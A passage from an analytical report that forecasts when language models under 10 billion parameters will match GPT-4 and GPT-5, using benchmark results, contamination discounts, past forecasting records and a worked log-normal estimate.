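Qwen3.5-9B is clearly ahead of GPT-4 on one test and level with it on the other two. That is good evidence of a match on exam questions, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done without the answer choices.

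### When a small model really is better at one thing

A small model can also beat a frontier model legitimately, through heavy training on one kind of task. Testing the model on new questions of that kind distinguishes this from contamination, because only a contaminated model's score falls.

Many models' benchmark gains come partly from genuine skill and partly from familiarity with the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Mistral 7B with extra training in mathematics. It beat the original by 43.5 points on GSM8K and by 39 points on the new questions, so about nine tenths of the improvement was genuine skill at school arithmetic.

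Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, provide a much purer example. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write scripts that speed up programs for graphics chips. It learned first from more than 100,000 examples found by an automatic search, and then by trial and error, with rewards for scripts that were correct and fast. On 116 programs that were not in its training data, its scripts were correct 91% of the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 78% of its attempts, the small model produced a correct program that ran more than ten times as fast as the default version, compared with 37% for Opus 5.

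This result is useful for anyone who needs such scripts, but it doesn't mean that an 8-billion-parameter model has matched GPT-6 Astra in general. The small model got none of these tasks right before its extra training, and its lead comes from that training, which the frontier models never had. It also wrote in a compact format designed for it, while the frontier models had to write complete programs in a specialised language. GPT-6 Astra's 9% probably reflects trouble with that language, because it scored 46% on a related task in which it improved an existing script.

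A much older kind of model can also beat a frontier model in the same way. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested models on identifying how the people and things named in a text are related. A tuned model with half a billion parameters beat GPT-5.4, which had no examples to learn from. So did RoBERTa, but it can only label text and can't hold a conversation, so its score doesn't show that it has caught up with GPT-5.4 overall. Christou and Tsoumakas write that their result does not mean small models are intrinsically stronger.

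Narrow tuning is likely to produce early matches in areas where developers have plenty of practice material and can check answers automatically, such as mathematics and short programs. A forecasting question about one such benchmark could resolve YES years before a question about general ability.

### Doing a job from start to finish

Exam questions and short programs leave out much of what people now use frontier models for. An agent has to take many steps, notice when something has gone wrong and decide when it has finished. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (October 2026) compared small and frontier models on this kind of work. In each task, the model had a command line and a job such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository.

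The two small models were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of it with extra training on command-line tasks. The frontier model was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the researchers could run under the same conditions. Suvarna and colleagues measured three abilities:

- To see whether a model could solve a task at all, they gave it 32 separate attempts.
- To see whether it could recognise a correct solution, they showed it 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and had it pick the one most likely to have worked.
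- To see whether it could judge its own chances, they asked it to estimate the probability of success before it started.

These are the results on TBLite, the easier of two benchmarks, with 100 tasks:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a single attempt | 42.0% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Success rate of the attempt it picked | 54.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
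| Overestimate of its own success rate, in points | 38 | 22 | 13 |

With 32 attempts, the small models came within 8 points of GLM-5.2. But the extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. When Qwen3.5-9B had to choose among its own attempts, its success rate was 54.2%, below GLM-5.2's 72.8% with one attempt. A programmer who already has a good set of automatic tests can get much closer to the 85% than someone who relies on the model to check its own work.

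On TBLite, the extra training that turned Qwen3.5-9B into Tmax-9B raised the success rate on a single attempt by 13 points. But when each model had 32 attempts per task, Tmax-9B solved no more tasks than Qwen3.5-9B. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at TBLite tasks it could already solve sometimes.

The small models also predicted their own success poorly. Qwen3.5-9B predicted it would succeed about 80% of the time, but it succeeded 42% of the time. On one task it predicted an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts. Suvarna and colleagues scored these predictions by their average squared error, where lower is better. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than a model that always answered "50%", which would have scored 0.25 or better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21.

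On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89 tasks, the single-attempt success rates were 21.6%, 31.5% and 62.3%. Tmax-9B needed 32 attempts to solve as many tasks as GLM-5.2 solved in one. The best systems on the public leaderboard did better than GLM-5.2, reaching 87.4%, while the best small model there reached 28.8%.

The study included only one frontier model, and the models that judged the attempts could read a record of each attempt but couldn't run tests. With better tools, a small model might recognise its own successes more often.

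### Was GPT-4 any better?

These results are more relevant to matching the frontier models of 2026 than to matching GPT-4, which was itself a poor agent. In WebArena, a 2023 test that uses copies of real websites, an agent based on GPT-4 completed about 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. Developers had not yet trained models extensively for this kind of work.

There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of GPT-4 and a small model from 2025 or 2026 on the same agent tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's 21.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 can't be compared with GPT-4's 14% on WebArena, because the tasks are different. GPT-4 probably wouldn't beat Qwen3.5-9B on command-line tasks, given how much agent training newer models receive. GPT-4 would still have an advantage when a task depended on obscure facts, which small models recall badly.

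There are also good reasons to believe some of the recorded matches. A developer would have to inflate several scores at once to move a model far up the ECI. Results on new questions support Phi-4's match with GPT-4. Microsoft tested Phi-4 on American mathematics contests held in November 2024, after it had collected the training data, and the model did better than GPT-4o. Memorised answers can't explain that result, though it covers only mathematics.

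Private tests tend to delay a match more than they prevent it. In the LessWrong comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models also caught up on private tests, but about four months later than on public ones.

### How much to discount a reported match

GSM1k gives a rough idea of how large the discount should be. Zhang and colleagues tested 22 models known to have fewer than 40 billion parameters and to score above 30% on GSM8K. All 22 did worse on GSM1k's new questions, by 4.1 points on average, or by 2.6 points with the second prompt. GPT-4 gained about one point with either prompt. A small model's lead over GPT-4 on a public test should therefore shrink by about 3 to 5 points on new questions, and in the worst case by about 9.

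That suggests the following rule for a match that a developer reports:

1. If someone else has tested the model on private questions, or on questions written after its training, use that result without a discount.
2. Otherwise, subtract 4 points from the model's lead on a public test. If nothing is left, don't count the match, and wait for a model with a larger lead.
3. Treat a lead of 4 to 9 points as a probable match and a larger lead as a secure one.
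4. Count it as a match on that kind of test only. To call it a general match, require a composite index such as the ECI, or leads on several different kinds of task, including one without answer choices.

The 4-point figure comes from testing models released by mid-2024 on school arithmetic, so it is only a starting point. A larger discount would be reasonable for HumanEval, since many of its problems have been found in training data.

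The rule changes some of the recorded lags. Phi-3 Medium led GPT-4 on HumanEval by 0.8 points in April 2024, too little to count. Qwen2.5-14B led by 5.1 points that September, a probable match, and Phi-4 led by 15.6 points in December, a secure one. This raises the HumanEval lag from 13 months to between 18 and 21. On GPQA Diamond, the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 still counts as a match because it led by 18 points, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version's lead of less than 3 points is too small. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-9B's lead of 1.8 points is too small to count until someone tests the model on new exam questions.

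## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Forecasters have usually expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Their errors were very large in 2022 and mostly modest for 2025. But very few of their questions limited model size, and forecasters gave two of those that did odds that now look much too low.

### Open models as capable as GPT-4

In Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), forecasters estimated the chance that the public could download a model at least as good as the original GPT-4 before 2025. The question opened on 28 September 2023 and resolved YES on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The community's final forecast was 99%, but by then the model was already out or about to be released, so the forecast is little evidence of foresight.

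Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* gave open models until 2027. It also resolved YES with a final forecast of 99%, but its score gives a hint of what forecasters thought earlier. Metaculus awards a yes-or-no forecast

$$\text{score} = 100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$$

where p is the probability given to what actually happened, and averages this over the life of the question. A constant 50% earns 0 and a constant 99% earns almost 99. The community earned 22.0, as much as a constant forecast of 58% would have. The true average was probably higher, because time left over after an early resolution counts as zero. If the question resolved 40% of the way to its deadline, for example, the typical forecast before then was about 73%. So the community leaned towards YES for most of that time without being at all sure.

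Lawrence (2023), in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance*, asked for a date instead of a probability. The question opened four days after GPT-4's release and used its MMLU score as the threshold. The last community estimate was 26 May 2025. Metaculus annulled the question that September without scoring it. The estimated date had passed by then, which suggests that forecasters either thought the event had happened or had stopped updating. On the ECI, a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in September 2024, eight months before the estimated date, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B. That model scored about a point below GPT-4 on MMLU in Microsoft's tests, so the forecast may have been closer on the benchmark the question used.

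RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) chose a harder target, an open model at the frontier itself. Their *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* has a separate question for each of several years. Metaculus resolved the 2024 question as NO and the 2025 question as YES, then annulled the 2026 question.

### The few questions about small models

Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* shows the odds on several related questions. The odds are undated but probably come from the first half of 2024, because one question concerns Mamba, a model design from December 2023, and another has a June 2024 deadline. The table compares the odds on four of these questions with what happened on the ECI, using the March 2023 GPT-4 as the baseline. Manifold's own resolutions could differ from these results.

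| Event | Odds | Outcome on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Open model as good as GPT-4 by June 2024 | 12% | No, a month too early |
| Open model as good as GPT-4 by the end of 2024 | 83% | Yes, Llama 3.1 405B in July |
| Model as good as GPT-4 running on one RTX 4090 by March 2025 | 35% | Yes, Phi-4 in December 2024 |
| Open model under 20 billion parameters beating GPT-4 on most language benchmarks by the end of 2024 | 13% | Yes, Phi-4 in December 2024 |

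Traders were very good on the first two questions, which had no size limit, and poor on the last two, which had one. Their average squared error was 0.02 on the first pair and 0.59 on the second, while always answering 50% would have given 0.25. Traders correctly expected an open model to match GPT-4 in the second half of 2024, but they seem to have thought that a small one would need much longer, when it needed five more months.

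Phi-4 decided both questions about small models, so the bad result there is one surprise counted twice. The last row is also arguable, because Phi-4 beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and HumanEval but trailed slightly on MMLU and LMArena. A strict judge might not have called that "most language benchmarks".

These four questions show why a good record of forecasting open models doesn't carry over to small ones. An open model can be any size, so the date of the first match depends heavily on whether a rich company releases a large one. Making a small model equally good is a separate technical problem. In the ECI data on later frontier models, the gap between the first open-weight match and the first small-model match ranged from zero months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13 months for o1-mini, though missing scores probably exaggerate the longest gaps.

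Traders did better on the question about the smallest model to match GPT-3.5 in 2025. One of the earlier commenters on Manifold put the current record at slightly over 16 gigabytes. Other traders then pointed to an 8-bit version of Qwen3-4B, at 4 to 6 gigabytes, and to Falcon-H1, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. By September the average expectation had fallen to 1.83 gigabytes, which looks about right. Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had released in April, scored 40.1% on GPQA, above the 35% the question required. It takes up about 1.7 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, though the compressed version may not keep that score. Traders had also seen most of the relevant models by then, so their estimate was more a summary of known results than a forecast.

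All the questions with a size limit were on Manifold, which uses play money, and only eight people had traded on the one about GPT-3.5. This is far too little evidence to estimate how accurate forecasts about small models generally are.

### Forecasts of benchmark records

Forecasts of the best score by a model of any size have a longer history. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had released the MATH benchmark, started a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Professional forecasters competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each of four benchmarks, predicting the record score for every June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, scored the first round. The table adds a later Hypermind forecast and three from a survey about 2025, which Epoch AI scored in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

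| Benchmark | Forecast made | Forecast for | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | Aug–Sep 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | Aug–Sep 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| MMLU | July 2022 | June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | Around the end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | Around the end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
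| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | Around the end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

The MATH forecast was the least accurate. The record was 6.9% when the contest began, and forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025, which was about three years too late. They were also unlucky, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts resolved.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look overconfident, but this doesn't explain the MATH error. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 90% chance that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded group, about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit. The 2022 result was already at the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

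Forecasters in the contest somewhat overestimated progress on its test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures. Their large underestimates were for language models, which are the subject of this report.

In the second year, accuracy varied by forecaster. Steinhardt published his predictions in July 2022. A year later, the MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was GPT-4's 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus community did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range, even though their forecasts closed a month after the other two.

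Part of the improvement must have come from seeing MATH scores jump by more than 40 points in 2022. Steinhardt had also listed the ways models might improve, from better prompts to training on more data, and estimated how much each could add. He still missed that larger models usually get more training data too. Two benchmarks are too few to show that this method works better than others, but a forecaster who has to write down each source of progress is less likely to assume there will be no progress.

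A larger tournament, also in 2022, had 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities they gave to outcomes that later occurred. Superforecasters (people with strong records on general questions) gave the MATH result a 9.3% chance and the MMLU result 7.2%, while experts in the subject gave 21.4% and 25%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't sceptical of all new technology.

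By 2025 the errors were smaller. Epoch AI judged most of the survey's median forecasts good, with Cybench the one clear exception. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result by six points, so that forecast was less accurate than it first appeared. The benchmarks differ from those of 2022, so the smaller errors could reflect easier questions as well as better forecasters. Still, none of the three 2025 results in the table was below the forecast.

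Forecasters who underestimate progress will predict too late a date for small models to match a fixed score, such as GPT-4's. If the question is instead whether small models will be within six months of the frontier, it isn't clear which way the forecast will be wrong, because the frontier will also be further ahead than expected.

### Simple trend lines

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, the result is a reason to start from a trend before adding any judgement.

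The choice of trend matters, however. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line through the gap in months between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take that date seriously. When he repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed at just under five months for the whole period. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two on coding, but had fallen slightly further behind on most of the other benchmarks.

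Model sizes show even more clearly that extrapolating a trend can fail. Erdil calculated that if frontier models had kept growing after GPT-4 as they had before it, the leading ones would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. He estimated that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet actually had about 200 billion and 400 billion, so the trend was too high by a factor of 25 to 50. The densing law, by contrast, gave roughly the right dates for small models to match GPT-4, though that may have been partly luck.

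### Did frontier models grow again?

Erdil then gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025, and gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that.

Some evidence supports the first forecast. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk told investors Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Those two models, which xAI released in 2025, would therefore have about 3 trillion parameters each, well above GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion.

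Neither of Erdil's examples has a published parameter count. Manifold's market *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4?* stood at 28% in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 came out. One trader thought OpenAI had built GPT-5 on top of GPT-4o, which would make it far smaller than GPT-4. Another guessed that it had 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The market's creator has deleted their account, and one trader asked whether the market would ever resolve.

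Indirect evidence on GPT-5 is mixed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes OpenAI moving away from ever-larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* links the change to disappointment with GPT-4.5, a large model that did worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Less compute doesn't necessarily mean fewer parameters, but these accounts don't suggest that OpenAI was rushing to build a larger model.

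Models from 2026 do seem to be bigger. Li estimated from their recall of obscure facts that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 5.3 trillion parameters and GPT-5.5 about 9.7 trillion. The critique *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show* accepts that recall predicts size better than ordinary benchmarks do, but argues that the relationship is weaker than claimed. So Erdil was probably right that frontier models would outgrow GPT-4, but may have been early in expecting most of them to do so in 2025. Nobody can properly score the 80% forecast without knowing the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

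His second forecast runs until 2028. A tenfold increase from 3 trillion parameters would be 30 trillion, and none of these estimates is close to that.

### Forecasts that can be scored later

Two open Manifold questions have explicit size limits. In one, *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence*, traders gave a 72% chance that before 2030 a model under 10 billion parameters will score above 75% on GPQA, 80% on SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and 95% on MATH. The model may search a fixed database but not the internet, and it gets one minute per question. Qwen3.5-9B has already passed the GPQA threshold, and a 7-billion-parameter model came within about two points of the MATH threshold in January 2025, so the outcome probably depends on SWE-bench Verified.

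The other, Manifold's *Can model 90% as good as o4-mini be created with open source*, stood at 18%. The model may have up to 40 billion active parameters if it is a mixture of experts, or 80 billion if it is dense. But its base model must date from June 2025 or earlier, and the builder may spend no more than $500 on computing, so a NO resolution would be weak evidence about small models in general.

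Osman (2026) made a bolder prediction in *The Desktop Frontier*, at a conference in mid-2026, and called it conservative. He runs a company that helps people run AI on their own machines. He expects that within about 18 months, a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory.

The 18-month forecast doesn't look conservative. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion total parameters, and an RTX 5090 can hold about 40 billion at 4 bits each, or about 25 billion if the model needs room for long reasoning. Matching GLM-5.2 at those sizes would take 4.2 to 4.9 halvings of the required parameter count. To fit those halvings into 18 months, the count would have to halve every 3.7 to 4.3 months, close to the densing law's rate of every 3.5 months. If it halved every six months, the match would come in the second half of 2028.

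Osman relies on the densing law, which the critique of Li's study calls "very suspect". He says he predicted in December 2025 that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one workstation card, and that one did by March. But he judged that prediction himself and named no benchmark.

The new prediction doesn't specify a benchmark either, and the choice of benchmark could determine whether it proves correct. Osman's example of rapid shrinking is Qwen3.6-27B, which he says beat a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model only two or three months older. By Alibaba's figures, the smaller model did better on some coding tests, but the larger one still wins several tests of knowledge and reasoning. One possible target for judging his prediction is GLM-5.2's 62.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder set of command-line tasks, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 21.6%.

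## How is a dated forecast put together?

This worked example uses the question drafted earlier, whether a model with fewer than 10 billion total parameters will match GPT-5 by 31 December 2027. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and the ECI is scaled so that it scores 150. The weights and probabilities below are this reference's own illustration, as of early December 2026. Readers who disagree with any of them can substitute their own and recalculate.

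### Has a small model already matched GPT-5?

The ECI doesn't provide a direct answer because the newest models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters date from September 2024. The question's fallback rule requires 85% on GPQA Diamond and 87% on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3.5-9B scores 81.7% and 82.5% by Alibaba's figures, so it meets neither threshold.

The other strong candidate is K2-Horizon 7B, which has 9.0 billion parameters despite its name. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi launched it on 3 September 2026, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* lists a score of 59.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, against 54.9% for GPT-5. The two models may have run in different software, so this is weak evidence even for that skill.

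One way to estimate a model's missing ECI is to find models with known ECIs and similar test results. The test scores in the table come from IFM's technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), and the ECIs come from Epoch AI's September table.

| Test | K2-Horizon 7B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | Inkling | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 44.6 | 43.4 | 44.9 | 55.1 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
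| SciCode, scientific programming | 33.6 | 43.4 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 50.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 19.5 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 31.9 | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science | 75.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 87.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 68.0 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 76.7 |
| τ³-Banking, tool use | 25.8 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 29.1 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| ECI | None | 142.4 | 145.0 | 148.7 | None | 152.0 |

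K2-Horizon 7B trails Gemma 4 31B on four of the six tests, by about ten points on two of them, and leads on the other two. That suggests an ECI of about 141, nine points below GPT-5's. The estimate could easily be off by three points either way, but probably not by nine.

A separate index supports the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters*, published on 2 December 2026, gives a 15-billion-parameter model a score of 11 on the firm's Intelligence Index. No model on the index with fewer total parameters scores as high. A Japanese news item, HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場*, gives Qwen3.8-27B a score of 20. Qwen3.8-27B is probably only a little better than GPT-5, as the next sections explain, so models under 10 billion parameters are still some way behind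 GPT-5. The chance that one has matched GPT-5 unnoticed is perhaps 2%, which is small enough to ignore.

### Fitting a curve to past lags

Lags can't be negative, and a few of them are very long, so a log-normal distribution suits them better than an ordinary bell curve. It assumes that the logarithm of the lag is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of a match within t months is

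$$P(\text{lag} \le t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The obvious problem is that no model under 10 billion parameters has a recorded match with any of these frontier models on the ECI, so there are no lags to fit. The nearest substitute is the class under 40 billion. The September table adds some matches that the August scores didn't show:

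| Small model | Lag in months behind each frontier model it was first to match | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | GPT-4 21, Claude 3 Opus 10, GPT-4 Turbo 8, GPT-4o 7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | o1-mini 11 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | o1 14 | 14 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Pro 13 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (estimated) | o3 16, o3-pro 14, GPT-5 12 | 13.9 |

Two of these matches are very close. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b leads o1-mini by 0.2 points, and Qwen3.6 35B-A3B leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.4. The last row depends on an estimate, because Epoch hasn't scored Qwen3.8-27B.

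The "typical lag" is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the lags and converting the result back to months. Taking the geometric mean again across the five rows gives 12.1 months. Averaging by row counts Phi-4 once instead of five times.

The next step is to adjust for the smaller size limit. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, models under 10 billion parameters took 1.5 to 2 times as long to match GPT-4o and o1-mini as models under 40 billion did, or about 1.65 times on average. Multiplying 12.1 months by 1.65 gives 20 months, so μ = ln 20 = 3.00. Adding the average difference on those tests, three and a half months, would instead put the typical match in late November 2026, and no match has appeared.

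The lags in the table imply a σ of about 0.3. That seems too low for an estimate based on only five small models and a size adjustment from two exams, so the illustration uses 0.45. About two thirds of lags should then fall between 13 and 31 months.

The deadline is 28.8 months after GPT-5's release:

$$P(\text{lag} \le 28.8) = \Phi\left(\frac{3.36 - 3.00}{0.45}\right) \approx 79\%$$

But 16 months have already gone by without a match, and the same formula gave a 31% chance of one in that time. Those early dates have to come out of the calculation:

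$$P(\text{lag} \le 28.8 \mid \text{lag} > 16) = \frac{0.79 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 70\%$$

The median moves from 20 months to 24, which is August 2027.

The 70% would rise to 85% if σ were 0.3 and fall to 58% if σ were 0.6. There isn't enough data to settle which value is right.

### Halving the size of a model that is already there

The size formula needs a starting model that has already reached 150. Three candidates appeared within about four months of each other in 2026. As the table shows, they give very different dates for when the required size would reach 10 billion parameters.

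| Starting model | ECI | Parameters (billions) | Released | Halvings needed | Date at 3.5 months per halving | Date at 6 months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | About 750 | Apr 2026 | 6.2 | Feb 2028 | May 2029 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | About 284 | Jul 2026 | 4.8 | Dec 2027 | Dec 2028 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Not scored | 27 | Aug 2026 | 1.4 | Jan 2027 | May 2027 |

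The size given for GLM-5.1 is that of its successor, GLM-5.2. The size given for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 is that of the original V4 Flash, assuming DeepSeek didn't change it.

Switching from GLM-5.1 to Qwen3.8-27B brings the date forward by 13 months at the fast rate and by two years at the slow one. With Qwen3.8-27B, the choice of rate changes the date by only four months, because the halving time is multiplied by the number of halvings left, which is small. The exact halving time therefore matters less here than whether Qwen3.8-27B is really as good as GPT-5.

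Qwen3.8-27B is probably at least as capable as GPT-5. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the model "truly astonishing" after it tied with GPT-5.6 Luna (ECI 156.2) and came within a point of both GLM-5.2 (ECI 152.0) and the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (ECI 155.2). The April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is easy to confuse with this August one, has an ECI of only 149.2, and merely equalling it would have left Qwen3.8-27B just short of GPT-5.

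The test results above also place Qwen3.8-27B near 150. It beats Inkling (148.7) on five of the six tests and GLM-5.2 on four.

Qwen's own figures are slightly less favorable. Qwen reports that the model scored 89.2% on GPQA Diamond, 30.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, which involves repairing real software. The first two scores are lower than those of Alibaba's own Qwen3.7-Plus (90.3% and 34.7%), which has an ECI of 148.3. But Qwen3.8-27B beats Qwen3.7-Plus on all the coding tests. A reasonable estimate for Qwen3.8-27B is an ECI of 151, with about a 65% chance that it's at least 150.

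The same figures show how fast models can improve without adding parameters. Qwen3.6-27B, from earlier in 2026, is the same size as Qwen3.8-27B. The newer model gained only 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond, where both were near the top, but 6.8 on Humanity's Last Exam and 8.2 on SWE-bench Pro. On DeepSWE, another coding test, the older model scored 13.3% and the newer one 42.2%.

If the required size had halved every 3.5 months since August, a model with about 13 billion parameters should match Qwen3.8-27B by now. But the best models of up to 15 billion parameters score about half as much as Qwen3.8-27B on the Artificial Analysis index. A slower rate looks safer, so the illustration uses five months per halving. At that rate, 1.4 halvings take seven months. The illustration adds two months for an actual release, because a trend line crosses a threshold before any model does.

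A match nine months after August 2026 would come in May 2027. The illustration treats this delay as log-normal too, with a median of nine months and a σ of 0.7. The spread is wide because the method relies on a single model, which Epoch hasn't scored and which may be unusually good for its size. Excluding the months that have already passed moves the median to June 2027 and gives a 78% probability of a match by the end of 2027.

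### Combining the two estimates

The lag method gets a weight of 60% and the size method 40%. The lags come from several small models, while the size method depends heavily on Qwen3.8-27B. The lag method uses that model too, so the two estimates aren't independent, and their agreement shouldn't add much confidence. The combined probability for each date is the weighted average:

| Estimate | By June 2027 | By December 2027 | By December 2028 | Median |
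|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past lags (60%) | 44% | 70% | 92% | Aug 2027 |
| Halving from Qwen3.8-27B (40%) | 54% | 78% | 94% | Jun 2027 |
| Combined | 48% | 73% | 93% | Jul 2027 |
| Combined, two months later | 36% | 67% | 91% | Sep 2027 |

The weights hardly matter in this case. Swapping them would change the probability for December 2027 by less than two points.

The last row corrects a weakness in both methods, which don't account for how good the best models under 10 billion parameters are today. Before the correction, they give a 10% chance of a match by mid-January 2027. That would take a jump of about nine ECI points in six weeks, which is hard to believe.

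A rough calculation gives the size of the correction. The best score among models under 10 billion parameters rose from 121.6 in April 2024 (Phi-3-small) to about 141 in September 2026 (K2-Horizon 7B), or 8 points a year. Models under 40 billion gained about 11 points a year between Phi-4 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. At those rates, gaining nine more points would take 10 to 13 months from September 2026, so the match would come between July and October 2027. Moving the combined curve two months later puts its median in the middle of that range. Forecasters have usually underestimated progress, so moving it further seems unwise.

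The illustrative forecast therefore has a median of September 2027, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to November 2028. The probability that someone releases a model this good by 31 December 2027 is 67%.

### From a good enough model to a YES

The question could still resolve NO if a good enough model exists but doesn't get the required scores. This is a serious risk for small models.

Epoch would have to start scoring models of a size it has mostly ignored for two years. Otherwise the fallback rule applies, and someone other than the developer has to run both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is being used less, and neither IFM's results for its small models nor Qwen's for Qwen3.8-27B include it. Scores on it also depend on factual knowledge, so a model could deserve an ECI of 150 for its coding and still score less than 87%.

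The question's limit of 64,000 reasoning tokens may also matter. IFM allowed K2-Horizon 7B up to 256,000 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis, the model used 99,000 tokens per task on the company's index. Many of those tasks are longer than an exam question, but small models rely on generating many tokens.

Release schedules add to the problem. A model released in December 2027 would have only three months to be scored. Few companies compete seriously in this size class, so one postponed release could decide the outcome. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in March that Qwen3.5-9B scored 32 on the version of the index then in use, twice the score of the best model under 10 billion parameters from any other developer. Alibaba doesn't seem to have replaced it. In November, IFM compared its 32-billion-parameter model with Qwen3.8-27B but its 7B with Qwen3.5-9B,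 presumably because there was no newer Qwen that small. Other developers have released models just above the size limit, such as Google's Gemma 4 12B.

A home-computer model as good as GPT-5 would attract a lot of attention, so somebody would probably test it. In the illustration, it has an 80% chance of getting a qualifying score in time, which lowers the probability from 67% to 54%.

Disputes could go either way. Some would be about size:

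- K2-Horizon 7B has 6.9 billion parameters if one leaves out the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, and 9.0 billion with them. It qualifies on either count, but a model sold as "9B" might not. Its smaller sibling, the 3.7B, really has 5.1 billion, so it would fail a 5-billion limit.
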